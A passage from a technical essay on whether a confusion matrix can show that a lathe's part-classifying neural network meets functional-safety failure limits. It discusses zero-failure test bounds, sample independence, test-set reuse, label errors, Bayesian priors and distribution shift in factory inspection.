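A functional safety engineer may object to the whole calculation because PFH describes hardware that fails at random. One relay may stick after two years and another after twenty. Nobody can predict which will stick first, but a large number of relays fail at a fairly steady rate, and the formulas rely on that steady rate. iTeh Standards' page on *ISO/DTR 13849-3*, a draft ISO report about calculating PFH, lists constant failure rates among the assumptions users must check for their own system.

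Because its weights are frozen, the lathe's classifier repeats its mistakes instead. Suppose a film of coolant makes D parts look like A parts. The lathe might run for a year without a dangerous error, until a batch arrives with this film and the classifier misreads all 24 D parts in an eight-hour shift. Engineers call this a systematic failure, meaning that its cause is built into the design and it recurs whenever the same conditions do. Replacing a stuck relay fixes the fault, but reinstalling the classifier doesn't, because the new copy has the same weights. Every other lathe using those weights has the same weakness.

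Hauke and colleagues count software and systematic failures among the aspects that engineers cannot quantify, so a low PFH is only one condition for a performance level. According to DGUV, the 2023 edition adds a subsection on systematic failures, which requires a plan for managing functional safety. That edition's software section contains no specific requirements for software that uses AI.

Aircraft developers make a similar distinction. Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that they apply numerical safety targets only to hardware. For software, they follow a development process that is more rigorous the more severe a failure would be.

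Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, believe that current functional safety standards forbid or strongly discourage safety requirements that state an explicit probability of failure. A learned component can give a wrong output even if its developers have followed their process perfectly, so it cannot meet such standards directly.

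The objection is correct that even if the builder could show that the classifier misreads fewer than one in three million D parts, this would not give the safety function level d. Using PFH to set the classifier's target is an analogy, though it may still be useful.

### A criterion from safety sensors

Pai's answer is that the classifier is fixed but its inputs vary. For every possible image $x$, let $w(x)$ be 1 if the classifier gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and let $\Pr(x)$ be how often that image occurs in use. The probability of failure is then

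$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_x w(x)\,\Pr(x)$$

For the lathe's dangerous error, the sum covers images of D parts, and $w(x)$ is 1 if the classifier labels the part as A. The classifier determines $w$, while $\Pr$ depends on the factory. If the coolant film appears on one D part in 10 million, and the classifier labels every such part as A but no other D parts, the dangerous error rate is $10^{-7}$ and the classifier meets its limit. If a new washing process leaves the film on every tenth D part, the rate rises to 0.1 even though $w$ is unchanged. An average error rate therefore makes sense for a systematic failure, but only for a stated mix of inputs.

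Engineers already accept this reasoning for some sensors. IEC TS 62998-1, a 2019 technical specification for safety-related sensors that protect people, limits the probability of a dangerous output because a sensor's reading can vary with its surroundings even when none of its components is broken. The limit is stricter where the sensor has to provide more safety.

Morikawa and Matsubara propose applying this criterion to learned components, because their outputs also vary with the environment. If $L$ is the upper limit of PFH and $r$ is the number of times an hour that the machine relies on the component, the probability $P$ of an acceptable output must satisfy

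$$P > 1 - \frac{L}{r}$$

With $L = 10^{-6}$ and $r = 3$, $P$ must exceed 0.99999967. This is the same limit as the lathe's, expressed as a success rate, so the calculation is at least consistent with a method from a published specification.

The specification also defines performance classes from A to F. Class C allows a dangerous output in $3.0 \times 10^{-6}$ of cases and class D in $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$, so the lathe's classifier would need class D (unrelated to part type D).

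Morikawa and Matsubara caution that the specification is not widely used, that engineers lack experience with the method, and that each industry should discuss whether it suits learned components. They also give the method and four alternatives, including a separate safety monitor, rough scores for cost and difficulty. Limiting the error rate tied for the best score, partly because it needs no extra hardware. The scores don't measure how much evidence is needed to show that the limit is met, which is the main difficulty at the lathe.

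Their worked example, a distance measurement with normally distributed errors, is also easier than a part classifier. If engineers have good reason to believe the errors follow that distribution, they can use a moderate number of measurements to estimate how often a very large error will occur. The lathe's classifier returns one of four names, and nobody has a comparable distribution for estimating how often it will mistake a D for an A. The sensor criterion is a sound reason to set the target at $3.3 \times 10^{-7}$, but it doesn't make the target easier to verify.

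### Why an aircraft system may miss one image in ten

Some safety-related classifiers have much looser limits. Pai derived one for an emergency braking system that detects No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis. A neural network checks each image from a forward-facing camera for a sign. A simple program counts the detections, and a controller alerts the crew if there are enough. The system can also brake the aircraft, but Pai's derivation covers only the alert.

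Aviation guidance allows a probability of $10^{-3}$ per flight hour for failures with minor effects. An earlier safety assessment of the system used a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine, to allocate $4 \times 10^{-4}$ per flight to missed signs. It then halved this figure, assuming an average of two signs per flight and a flight time of four hours. Pai kept the resulting target of $2 \times 10^{-4}$ per taxi operation.

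The system uses 12 images to decide whether there is a sign and needs detections in at least six. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If the network has the same probability $p$ of missing the sign in each image, independently of the others, the probability of failure is

$$\Pr(\text{sign missed}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{12-i}$$

The probability of failure reaches $2 \times 10^{-4}$ when $p$ is about 0.124. Pai set the limit at 0.1, which lowers that probability to about $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and leaves some margin.

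A miss rate of 0.1 is 300,000 times the lathe's limit. A factor of 600 comes from the aircraft's looser safety target, which is $2 \times 10^{-4}$ per taxi operation, compared with $3.3 \times 10^{-7}$ per D part for the lathe. The aircraft's target is looser because a missed alert has minor effects and the pilot, who is also watching for signs, remains the main protection. The remaining factor of 500 comes from combining 12 images.

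That second factor assumes that misses are independent, but misses in successive video images of the same sign are not. Suppose dirt on one sign in ten makes the network miss that sign in all 12 images, while it detects the other signs in every image. Its miss rate per image is 0.1, as required, but the system misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the target rate.

Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent and uses the assumption only to set requirements. To verify them, developers have to test the network and the counting program on realistic, related images, and the requirement of $2 \times 10^{-4}$ for the complete detection component still applies. A test against that requirement would expose the dirty signs, which a test of single images might miss. Pai also leaves false alarms for future work and says that this makes the present requirements too optimistic.

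The lathe's builder therefore can't relax the limit by taking 12 photographs of each part. The part, lamp and camera would be the same each time, so the classifier would probably repeat its mistake. A second check could justify a looser limit only if its mistakes had different causes.

### From a confusion matrix to the whole machine

The calculations so far start with the hazard and end with a limit on errors. Engineers can also work in the other direction, from measured errors to the probability that the whole system behaves safely. This second calculation is the strongest argument for using the confusion matrix, because it uses the individual cells that an accuracy figure merges.

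*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) demonstrates this with a simulated car approaching a place where there may be a pedestrian, another object or nothing. The car must stop for a pedestrian and must not stop otherwise. At each step, the classifier outputs one of these three classes, and the controller changes the car's speed accordingly.

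The confusion matrix gives the probability of each report. In one matrix from Badithela and colleagues, the classifier recognises a pedestrian in 10 of 15 cases, reports another object in 2 and reports nothing in 3. They combine these probabilities with the controller's rules to build a Markov chain, a model that gives the probability of moving from each state of the system to the next. A standard program then calculates the probability that the car meets its safety requirement.

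The results depend on the machine as well as the classifier. With the same matrix, a car with a higher maximum speed is generally less likely to stop for the pedestrian, because it has fewer chances to recover from a wrong answer. For a car starting at the highest speed, the paper multiplies the probabilities of ten steps, nine at 12/15 and the last at 10/15. It prints the result as 0.895, but the product is about 0.09.

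They also varied the balance between missed pedestrians and false detections. Reducing misses made the car more likely to stop when it should, but also to stop unnecessarily. No setting was best for every requirement. The lathe's developers face a similar choice. They could make the classifier report D more readily and accept that the lathe would turn more light parts too slowly.

The method is limited because it treats classification errors as the only source of uncertainty and draws a new answer at every step, as if the classifier might recognise a pedestrian it had just missed. A systematic error could persist at every step. Another limitation is that the probabilities come from test images. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), which uses the same approach, assigns one error a probability of 0.043 because a network misread one state as another in 91 of 2,101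 test images.

The calculation is simple for the lathe because the classifier gives one answer per part and the dangerous error has its own cell. That cell is zero, so multiplying three D parts an hour by the error rate gives zero dangerous events an hour. If the classifier had read one of the 1,000 test Ds as an A, the result would be 0.003 events an hour, 3,000 times the target. A single photograph can change the result this much because 1,000 D parts are far too few to measure an error rate of one in three million.

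## What a confusion matrix establishes

The lathe's confusion matrix has a zero in the cell for D parts read as A, and the limit for that error is one in three million D parts. A classifier with an error rate thousands of times above the limit could also have produced that zero. Some of the percentages that developers calculate from the other cells change with the mix of parts on the line.

### Rows, columns and the mix of parts

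The accuracy of 99.7% counts every error the same, whether it is dangerous or merely costly.

Recall and precision are calculated for one type at a time. Recall for D uses the D row, which shows that the classifier recognised 997 of the 1,000 D parts. Precision for D uses the D column, which shows that the classifier answered D 1,006 times and was right 997 times.

$$\text{recall}_D = \frac{997}{1000} = 99.7\% \qquad \text{precision}_D = \frac{997}{997+2+3+4} = 99.1\%$$

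A quarter of the test images show D parts, but only 5% of the parts in production are type D. This share, called the prevalence, affects precision. It doesn't affect recall, because each row of the matrix contains only parts of one type. In an average hour the lathe receives 3 D parts and 57 others. The classifier recognises 3 × 0.997 = 2.991 of the D parts. In the test it called 9 of the 3,000 other parts D, or 0.3%, so in production it will call 57 × 0.003 = 0.171 of them D every hour.

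$$\text{precision}_D\ \text{in production} = \frac{2.991}{2.991+0.171} = 94.6\%$$

About one D answer in 112 was wrong in the test, and about one in 18 will be wrong at the lathe, although the classifier is the same. The lathe figure assumes that the other 57 parts are split equally among A, B and C. If they were all type C, precision would fall to 92.9%. Accuracy does not reflect the drop in precision between the test and the lathe. It stays at 99.7% under the 5% mix because the classifier correctly identifies D parts and other parts at the same rate.

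The safety engineer cares more about wrong A answers than wrong D answers, and precision is a poor guide to their danger. Suppose the classifier read 0.3% of D parts as A. It would give about 19 correct A answers an hour and 0.009 dangerous ones, so its precision for type A would be about 99.95%, but the lathe would still throw a part about every 111 hours. D parts are too rare to make much difference to the A column, so the engineer should use the D row to find the share of D parts that the classifier reads as A.

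That share can also mislead on its own. A classifier that labelled every part D would make no dangerous errors but would be useless. In *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers*, Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem by reporting two figures in a fixed order. Their example is software that estimates customers' ages at self-service tills. Missing a minor is a legal matter, while stopping an adult takes up some of a shop assistant's time. They first set the age threshold just above the highest age the software estimates for any minor in the test set, so that it catches every minor. They then report the share of adults who pass without a check.

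The number of minors in the test greatly affected the results. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues compared two kinds of neural network on the same collection of face photographs. With 60 minors in the test, the first network let 51% of adults pass and the second 40%. With 1,550 minors, the figures were 5% and 34%. The larger set included minors whose ages the first network greatly overestimated, so its threshold had to be raised. A shop that relied on the small test would have chosen the network that did worse on the larger one.

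### What zero errors can rule out

Let $p$ be the share of D parts that the classifier reads as A. If the test parts are independent, the chance of no such error among $n$ of them is $(1-p)^n$. With 1,000 parts and an error rate of 1%, this chance is about 1 in 23,000, so the lathe's test is strong evidence against a rate that high. But a classifier with an error rate of 0.1%, which is 3,000 times the limit, would still pass 37% of the time.

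Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%. They look for the error rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance, and treat higher rates as ruled out with 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 1,000 parts this gives 0.00299, or 0.30%. For large $n$, the rule of three gives the approximation $p \approx 3/n$, because $\ln 0.05 \approx -3$ and $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$ when $p$ is small.

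At 3 D parts an hour, a rate of 0.30% means one dangerous event in about 111 hours, or less than five days of continuous production. The classifier may be far better than that, but the test can't show it. The 95% means that a classifier with a true rate above 0.30% would produce a clean result in fewer than 5% of such tests. It isn't the probability that this classifier's rate is below 0.30%, which also depends on what the engineer had reason to believe before the test.

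| Independent D parts without a dangerous error | Upper bound on the error rate | Dangerous events at that rate | Production time to collect the parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% | One in 4.6 hours | 13 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | One in 111 hours | 14 days |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | One in 46 days | 139 days |
| 100,000 | 0.0030% | One in 1.3 years | 3.8 years |
| 9 million | 0.000033% | One in 114 years | 340 years |

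The last column is always about three times the one before it. To show with 95% confidence that dangerous events are at least a year apart on average, the cell would have to run for three years without one.

### Nine million D parts

The last row of the table is the lathe's limit of $3.3 \times 10^{-7}$. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues use the same formula turned round to give the number of samples:

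$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 3.3 \times 10^{-7})} \approx 9\ \text{million}$$

Ruling out error rates of 5%, 0.5% and 0.2% required only 60, 600 and 1,500 samples, respectively. The paper calls the formula for these sample sizes a rule of thumb because it assumes that every sample is equally likely to fail.

Nine million parts is also the minimum, because it is enough only if the classifier makes no dangerous errors on them. With one such error, the builder would need about 14 million parts instead. A classifier whose dangerous-error rate is exactly at the limit would fail the nine-million-part test 95% of the time, and one with a tenth of that rate would still fail about a quarter of the time.

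Software engineers reached similar numbers decades ago. In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, considered an aircraft system that is allowed a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ in a ten-hour flight in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Its average time to failure would have to be $10^{10}$ hours. Seeing one failure would take over a million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

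Their conclusion of infeasibility applies to failure rates below $10^{-7}$ an hour, which they call ultrareliability. The lathe's lenient target of $10^{-6}$ an hour falls in the range they call moderate. The performance level e that the risk graph suggested would lower the target to $10^{-7}$ or less, and a test would then need at least 90 million parts.

Butler and Finelli also describe an exception for systems that receive few inputs, because a computer can run through many years' worth of them quickly. The exception seems to fit the lathe. If the classifier needs a tenth of a second per image, it can process nine million images in about ten days. But somebody has to obtain the images, and the lathe receives only three D parts an hour. Somebody also has to determine the right answer for each image, which Butler and Finelli expected to take longer than running the program. At five seconds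 per label, checking them all would take one person 12,500 hours.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examined several kinds of evidence besides testing and concluded that no method then existed for validating ultra-high dependability in complex software. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on that paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found its basic message still valid. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but doubts about the test equipment and about how to decide whether an answer is right then limited what anyone could claim. They also objected to readers attributing to them a fixed ceiling of $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-5}$ failures per demand, since the ceiling depends on the system and the evidence available.

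*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the software part of IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard, nevertheless recommends statistical testing, most strongly for the highest safety level. It also reports that another part of the standard acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

A thousand lathes, each running 4,000 hours a year, would shorten the wait to nine months, since together they would machine 12 million D parts a year and nine million are needed. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (Kaindl and Kramer, 2020) points out that an annex to IEC 61508 gives guidance on estimating failure probabilities from earlier use, provided that the software is exactly the same, so every lathe would have to keep the same weights throughout. The lathes would also need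 some other protection during those nine months, because a classifier at the 0.30% bound would misread about 27,000 D parts as A. The factories would have to notice every misreading for a count of zero to be reliable.

### How many samples are in 1,000 images

The sample size in the formula is the number of independent parts. Suppose the developers had only 40 type D parts and made 1,000 images by photographing each one 25 times, turning it slightly between shots. If a part has a mark that makes it look like an A, the mark will probably be visible in most of its 25 images. If it has no such mark, all 25 will probably be easy to classify. In the extreme case, the classifier gets either all the images of a part right or all of them wrong. The test then has only 40 independent samples, and the bound is 7.2% instead of 0.30%.

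The truth usually lies between these figures. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of samples from the number of images per part, $m$, and the correlation $\rho$ between results for the same part:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation $\rho$ of only 0.1, the 1,000 images are equivalent to about 294 independent ones, and the bound is 1.0%. This is a rough guide because the formula was made for averages and $\rho$ cannot be estimated from a test without errors. Without a good argument for a lower correlation, the builder should count parts rather than images.

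Even 1,000 different parts may provide fewer than 1,000 independent tests. If they all came from one casting batch and the developers photographed them on one morning, they share a surface, lamp and coolant. The results then provide little evidence of how the classifier performs when a coolant film appears once a month.

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, measured how much the choice of unit matters. They studied networks that find cars in lidar data (distance measurements from a laser scanner) and discarded detections the networks were uncertain about. They wanted to know whether an uncertainty cut-off chosen under one condition would keep wrong detections below a limit under another. For a 1% limit, the zero-failure formula requires at least 299 independent units to choose the cut-off and, because the test uses a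 stricter confidence level, at least 368 to test it.

One of the two public datasets Patel and Jung used has 6,019 frames for testing the detector, but these come from only 150 recordings of about 20 seconds each, and neighbouring frames show the same cars half a second apart. When Patel and Jung treated frames as independent, 168 of their 240 tests were conclusive. When they treated whole recordings as the units, only 5 were, and neither dataset was large enough to show that the detector met the 1% limit.

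Patel and Jung acknowledge that counting recordings may be too strict, because it ignores the variation within each one. It may also be too lenient, since several recordings can come from the same vehicle on the same day. Their default, using the larger unit unless there is evidence that the smaller ones are independent, is still the sensible one for the lathe. They also ran into the problem of the classifier that always answers D. When they counted frames, the transferred cut-offs that met the 1% limit did so by discarding at least 71% of the correct detections.

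### Choices made after seeing the results

The lathe's developers could have guaranteed their zero count of D parts classified as A. Suppose they add a rule that the lathe treats a part as D whenever its D score is above some threshold, even if another type scores higher. They run the test, find that the lowest D score of any D part is 0.021, and set the threshold at 0.02. The lathe then treats every D part in the test as D, and the same method would work for any classifier, however poor.

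Ivrissimtzis and colleagues choose their threshold this way and warn that the result may be optimistic compared with a threshold fixed in advance. The 0.30% bound can still hold after one such choice. If the developers always set the threshold at the lowest score among 1,000 independent D parts, the chance that more than a share $p$ of future D parts will score below it is still $(1-p)^{1000}$, so the bound holds. It no longer holds when the developers have more freedom, for example to choose between models or adjust a separate threshold for each type until the unwanted errors disappear.

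Reusing a test set lets developers choose a version of the classifier that did well by chance. Suppose they try 20 versions on the same 4,000 images, and each version's true rate of misreading D parts as A is 0.30%. Each has a 5% chance of making none of these errors on the test set. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one version made none would be $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Versions trained on the same photographs make similar mistakes, so the real chance is lower, but it is probably still well above 5%.

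If the developers fixed the 20 versions before the test, they can correct for this by dividing the 5% by 20 (the Bonferroni correction). Setting $(1-p)^{1000}$ to 0.0025 raises the bound to 0.60%. The increase is modest, but the correction requires an honest count of every version they tried.

No such correction works if developers study the misread images, add similar ones to the training set and test on the same images again. They need new test images, because the new score partly measures how well they fixed those particular errors. Patel and Jung split their data into three parts, one for listing possible cut-offs, one for choosing a cut-off and one for testing it, and recorded their limits before calculating any results.

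### Wrong labels

One wrong label can largely determine the result of a test in which a single error matters. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues show this with photographs of 215 people recorded as aged 6 to 17, whose ages other people had guessed. The threshold would have to be 43 to catch them all, because the database listed one person who looked about 43 as 6, clearly a clerical error. Without that entry, the threshold would be 29. The researchers count this sensitivity partly as an advantage, because an average over hundreds of people would have hidden the mistake.

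At the lathe, the more worrying labelling mistake is one that makes the result look better. Suppose someone labelled a D part as A, and the classifier also read it as A. The matrix counts this as one of the 998 correct A answers, although reading a D part as A is the dangerous error. Moving that one image to the correct cell would raise the bound from 0.30% to about 0.47%. Developers who check only the 12 disagreements between label and classifier would miss it.

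The problem grows with the size of the test. If labellers make one mistake in 10,000, nine million labels contain about 900 wrong ones, while a classifier at the limit makes about three dangerous errors. The labels would have to be more reliable than the classifier they are used to test. Type D parts are heavy, so the developers can easily fix this for type D by weighing each part before photographing it and keeping the weight with the image.

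### Whether more images would help

Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, argue that in most fields no number of images is enough to validate a classifier, because of how people choose them. In a random sample, every image has a known chance of selection. Most datasets are closer to quota samples, in which the collectors decide how many images of each class they want and take whatever is convenient. If convenient images are also easier to classify, the measured accuracy is too high, and adding more of them doesn't correct it.

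They express this with a formula for the expected squared error of a measured accuracy. Here $N$ is the number of images the model could meet, $n$ the number in the test, $\sigma^2$ the variance of right and wrong answers, and $\rho$ the correlation between an image's being in the test and the model's getting it right:

$$\text{MSE} = E[\rho^2] \times \frac{N-1}{n}\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right) \times \sigma^2$$

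In a random sample, the correlation $\rho$ differs from zero only by chance. Goldman and Tsotsos calculate that if $\rho$ is 0.1, a test on half of all possible images is no more informative than a random sample of 100. They also cite a survey of 250,000 people that was about as informative as a random sample of 10.

Over 20 years, the lathe might machine 240,000 D parts. If the developers tested 1,000 of them, and the correlation was only 0.01 because the photographer tended to skip dirty ones, then by the formula the test would be as informative as a random sample of about 42. Testing 10,000 with the same correlation would raise that to only about 435. More images do help here, because the lathe handles far fewer parts than a self-driving car encounters scenes.

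Goldman and Tsotsos's further claim that withheld test sets have little statistical foundation is too strong for a production line. They make an exception for a hospital that keeps every X-ray it takes in a year. If its X-rays don't change much from year to year, the collection can serve as a random sample for that hospital. The lathe's camera also photographs every part, so the builder can keep all the images from a period, or draw from them at random, and apply the zero-failure bound to that line for as long as its conditions stay the same. The bound still holds if the builder takes 1,000 of each type, provided the choice within type D is random.

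### Correcting the errors and testing again

Developers usually correct the errors a test finds and then test again, and it seems reasonable to treat a record of steady improvement as some evidence of reliability. Software engineers do this with reliability growth models, which predict when the next failure will occur from the intervals between earlier ones.

Butler and Finelli applied such a model to a program that failed on 98% of inputs after its first correction and on 0.08% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 corrections, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. Finding the last fault would still take 42 years for a slower system that receives one input a minute and is tested at a thousand times real speed.

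Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows down because faults that cause frequent failures show up early. The remaining faults rarely cause failures, so correcting each one improves the program less. In the command and control system they describe, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the expected time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70.

A programmer can often limit a correction to a few lines, but retraining a neural network may change every weight, so the new version may misclassify D parts that the old one classified correctly. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even an ordinary program correction can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes, and that confidence returns only after the program has run for a long time without failing. The 1,000 clean D results are evidence about the old weights, so the count of clean results restarts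 at zero after retraining.

Kaindl and Kramer propose a procedure of this kind for learned classifiers. The developers train a model, calculate an upper bound on its error rate, and, if the bound is too high, add training data and repeat. They then use the final bound in the hazard calculation for the whole system. Kaindl and Kramer want to use theoretical bounds as well as test results. These bounds add a margin to the measured error that depends on the model and its training data. In 2020 those margins were still orders of magnitude too large for deep networks. They also note that adding selected data in each round may break the assumption that training and test images come from the same source.

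### Whether prior evidence can replace testing

All these numbers are calculated from the test results alone. Engineers may also know other relevant facts, such as that D has a wider flange or that the same network has worked for years on similar parts. Bayesian methods express such knowledge as a probability distribution over the error rate, called the prior, and use the test results to update it.

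This can reduce the testing needed. If the prior knowledge is worth $m$ earlier D parts without a dangerous error, then after $n$ more in the test, the 95% upper limit is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/(m+n+1)}$$

With no prior knowledge ($m = 0$), 1,000 test parts give the same 0.30% as before. To reach $3.3 \times 10^{-7}$ with the same test, the prior knowledge would have to be equivalent to about 8.99 million parts. The arithmetic is sound, but nearly all the evidence would come from the prior, so an assessor would have to examine the prior instead of the test.

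Fraunhofer IKS's *Metrics as an indicator of AI safety* applies a related Bayesian method to road signs. A network recognised 470 of 480 construction signs, a recall of 98%. Because the sample is small, the institute lowers this to 96%, the bottom of the range that contains the true value with 95% probability. It then subtracts another percentage point for uncertainty about the network's calibration. That deduction is harder to justify, since poor calibration doesn't change how many of the 480 signs the network recognised.

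A different kind of prior knowledge could have more effect. Suppose the engineer has good reason to think, with a probability of 90%, that the classifier never reads a D as an A. The remaining 10% is the probability that it has a flaw and does so at some fixed rate. After 1,000 clean results, the probability of a flaw depends on that rate:

| Error rate if the classifier is flawed | Probability of a flaw before the test | After 1,000 clean results |
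|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.0005% |
| 0.3% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 0.001% | 10% | 9.9% |

The test almost rules out flaws that cause frequent errors. It provides almno evidence about a flaw with an error rate of 0.001%, which is still 30 times the limit. Prior evidence would have to rule out flaws with error rates between that limit and 0.30%, where 1,000 images are of little use.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say that engineers should treat good development practice and proofs as evidence that a program contains no faults at all, rather than as evidence for a particular failure rate. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) discusses how to judge such assessments. The idea is attractive for a short control program, but the lathe's developers don't have the evidence to claim a 90% probability that a neural network fitted to photographs will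 never misread any D part.

Littlewood and Strigini found in 1993 that combining different sources of evidence supports stronger claims, but for some real applications the result still fell short by several orders of magnitude. In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop also finds that tests can't establish a low enough bound for systems such as aircraft electronics. Experience gives little reason to choose optimistic priors either. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) observes that expensive analyses behind claims of very improbable accidents often turn out to be wrong. The lathe's builder can use prior evidence to support a claim somewhat below 0.30%, but it would be rash to rely on it to close a 9,000-fold gap.

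### What a performance report should contain

ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2022), better known as TS 4213, is a technical specification for assessing how well machine-learning classifiers perform. It treats accuracy as one measure among many, alongside the confusion matrix, precision and recall, and has a separate clause on reporting. It also lists conditions that the people running an assessment should control. Several of its topics correspond to the weaknesses described above, and the lathe's developers could use them as a checklist:

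| Topic in TS 4213 | What to report for the lathe |
|---|---|
| Data representativeness and bias | How the developers chose the 1,000 D parts, and from which batches and shifts |
| Information leakage | Whether any part appears in both the training and the test images |
| Ground truth | Who labelled the parts, and whether anyone weighed them |
| Confusion matrix | All 16 cells |
| Precision and recall | Both figures for each type, with the share of that type in production |
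| Multiple comparisons | How many versions and thresholds the developers tried on the test set |

The specification also covers significance tests, such as McNemar's test, which developers use to check whether one classifier is really better than another on the same images. That helps them choose a model, but the better classifier's error rate may still be far above the lathe's limit. None of the headings in TS 4213 concerns hazards, tolerable error rates or the number of samples a test needs. The lathe's developers would have to add the number of independent D parts, the 0.30% bound that follows from it and the limit of $3.3 \times 10^{-7}$ themselves.

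## Checking whether the test images represent the production line

The lathe's 0.30% bound applies only to D parts that reach the camera under the same mix of conditions as the 1,000 in the test. Suppose the developers photographed only clean parts, but in production 2% of D parts carry a film of coolant, and the classifier misclassifies half of those as A. The test would show no dangerous errors, however many clean parts the developers added. At the lathe, 1% of D parts would spin at the wrong speed, causing a dangerous event about every 33 hours.

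As in Pai's sum over images, the error rate depends on how often each condition occurs. If a condition is rarer in the test than in production, developers can reweight the results, provided they know its share of the images in each. But when the test omits a condition entirely, any dangerous error rate up to 100% in that condition is consistent with the test result. Researchers call a difference between the images used to develop a model and the images it receives in service a distribution shift.

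### How a factory departs from its test set

| Change at the lathe | Effect on the image | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| New lamp or lens | Different brightness, colour or sharpness | A, B, C or D |
| Coolant or swarf (metal chips) on the part | Glare and hidden edges | A, B, C or D |
| New supplier | Different surface finish | A, B, C or D |
| Part turned over | The other face | A, B, C or D |
| Part type nobody listed | Unfamiliar shape | None |
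| Two parts at once | Overlapping outlines | None |

The classifier cannot be right in the last two rows, because softmax always divides the score among the four listed types. *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing* (2026) warns that a model trained on few samples may confidently give a known label to a defect unlike any in its training data. A new type E, as heavy as D, would be just as dangerous if the classifier labeled it A, but the confusion matrix has no row for E.

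Moving a model to another production line can change several conditions at once. According to *Photovoltaic Defect Image Generator with Boundary Alignment Smoothing Constraint* (2025), images of solar cells from different lines vary in resolution, background brightness and grid line spacing. *Domain Adaptation for Image Classification of Defects in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2025) deals with chip defects that appear on a plain background in one product technology, over horizontal lines in another and among square shapes in a third.

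### When the tray gives the answer away

Suppose the factory delivers D parts in blue trays and all others in grey ones, and the edge of the tray is visible in every photograph. The network can then score well by learning that blue means D. This is shortcut learning, in which a model uses a clue that correlates with the class in the training images but has nothing to do with the part. The test photographs show the same trays, so the shortcut raises the test score, but it fails when D parts come in a grey tray.

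The developers can check whether the classifier relies on the tray by photographing the same 50 D parts in both tray colours. If it recognises the parts only in blue trays, it has learned to identify them by the tray. The developers can then crop the tray out of the images or use one tray colour for all parts, and train the classifier again.

Madavath, Aubeeluck and colleagues (2026), in *Catalogue Photography as a Cold Start*, found a shortcut of this kind. They wanted to recognise the head shape and tooth profile of rotary milling tools on a packaging line, but no images from the line existed, so they trained their networks on images from the manufacturer's catalogue. The networks learned to use the catalogue's studio colours. Converting all the images to greyscale raised accuracy on real photographs by 22 percentage points, more than any other change they tried.

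Removing colour may leave other shortcuts in place. One of their networks used edge maps, which show only outlines. It was the second best at separating the catalogue's tooth profiles, but on real photographs it did worse than a general-purpose network with no training on these tools.

### Splitting by batch, day and camera

A random split hides shortcuts and shifts because it puts images from every batch and every day in both the training and test sets. The milling tool catalogue shows the same tool with several coatings, so a random split put nearly identical images in both sets. With that split, accuracy was about 97% on the catalogue and about 51% on real photographs. When Madavath and colleagues kept all images of a tool in the same set, their best configuration scored 91.6% on the catalogue and 55.6% on real photographs.

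Most of the gap remained under the better split because every catalogue image still came from a studio, and a split can only test for differences that exist in the collection. The field figure is rough because there were only 97 real photographs. None of them came from the packaging line, so Madavath and colleagues treat the gap as a lower bound.

Bauer, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Dataset and Baseline for Deep Learning-Based Visual Quality Inspection in Remanufacturing*, split one collection of images in four ways to measure the effect on the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. They made 15,588 image patches of the teeth on 46 parts from two used car gearboxes and labelled each patch as acceptable or not. They split the patches at random, by camera setting (which separates the two sides of a part's teeth), by part, and by category of component.

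Every fully trained model scored over 96% on the random split. Scores fell on the other three splits, and on categories absent from training they averaged between 63% and 71%, depending on the model. That last split is harder than anything expected at the lathe, which has four listed part types. But the lower scores are a reason for caution if a factory wants to reuse an inspection model on a new product because it scored 96% on the old one.

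The developers of the lathe classifier should train it three times, leaving out whole production batches, then whole days, then one of the cameras, and report the accuracy on the left-out images each time. If accuracy drops only when they leave out a camera, they should look at how the cameras' images differ. Each run produces different weights, so the three figures describe the training method. The classifier used at the lathe still has to be tested on batches that played no part in its development.

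The validation images also need to be checked against the production line. *Cross-Scenario Industrial Defect Detection via Domain-Robust Training and Metric-Aligned Selection* (2026) points out that the version of a circuit-board inspection model that best locates defects in local validation images may raise too many false alarms when the appearance of good boards changes.

### Writing the operating domain as measurements

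The developers cannot test whether a photograph meets a condition such as "normal workshop lighting". They can test whether the light at the part was between 800 and 1,200 lux. For the lathe, the written operating domain might begin like this:

| Condition | Permitted range | How the builder measures it |
|---|---|---|
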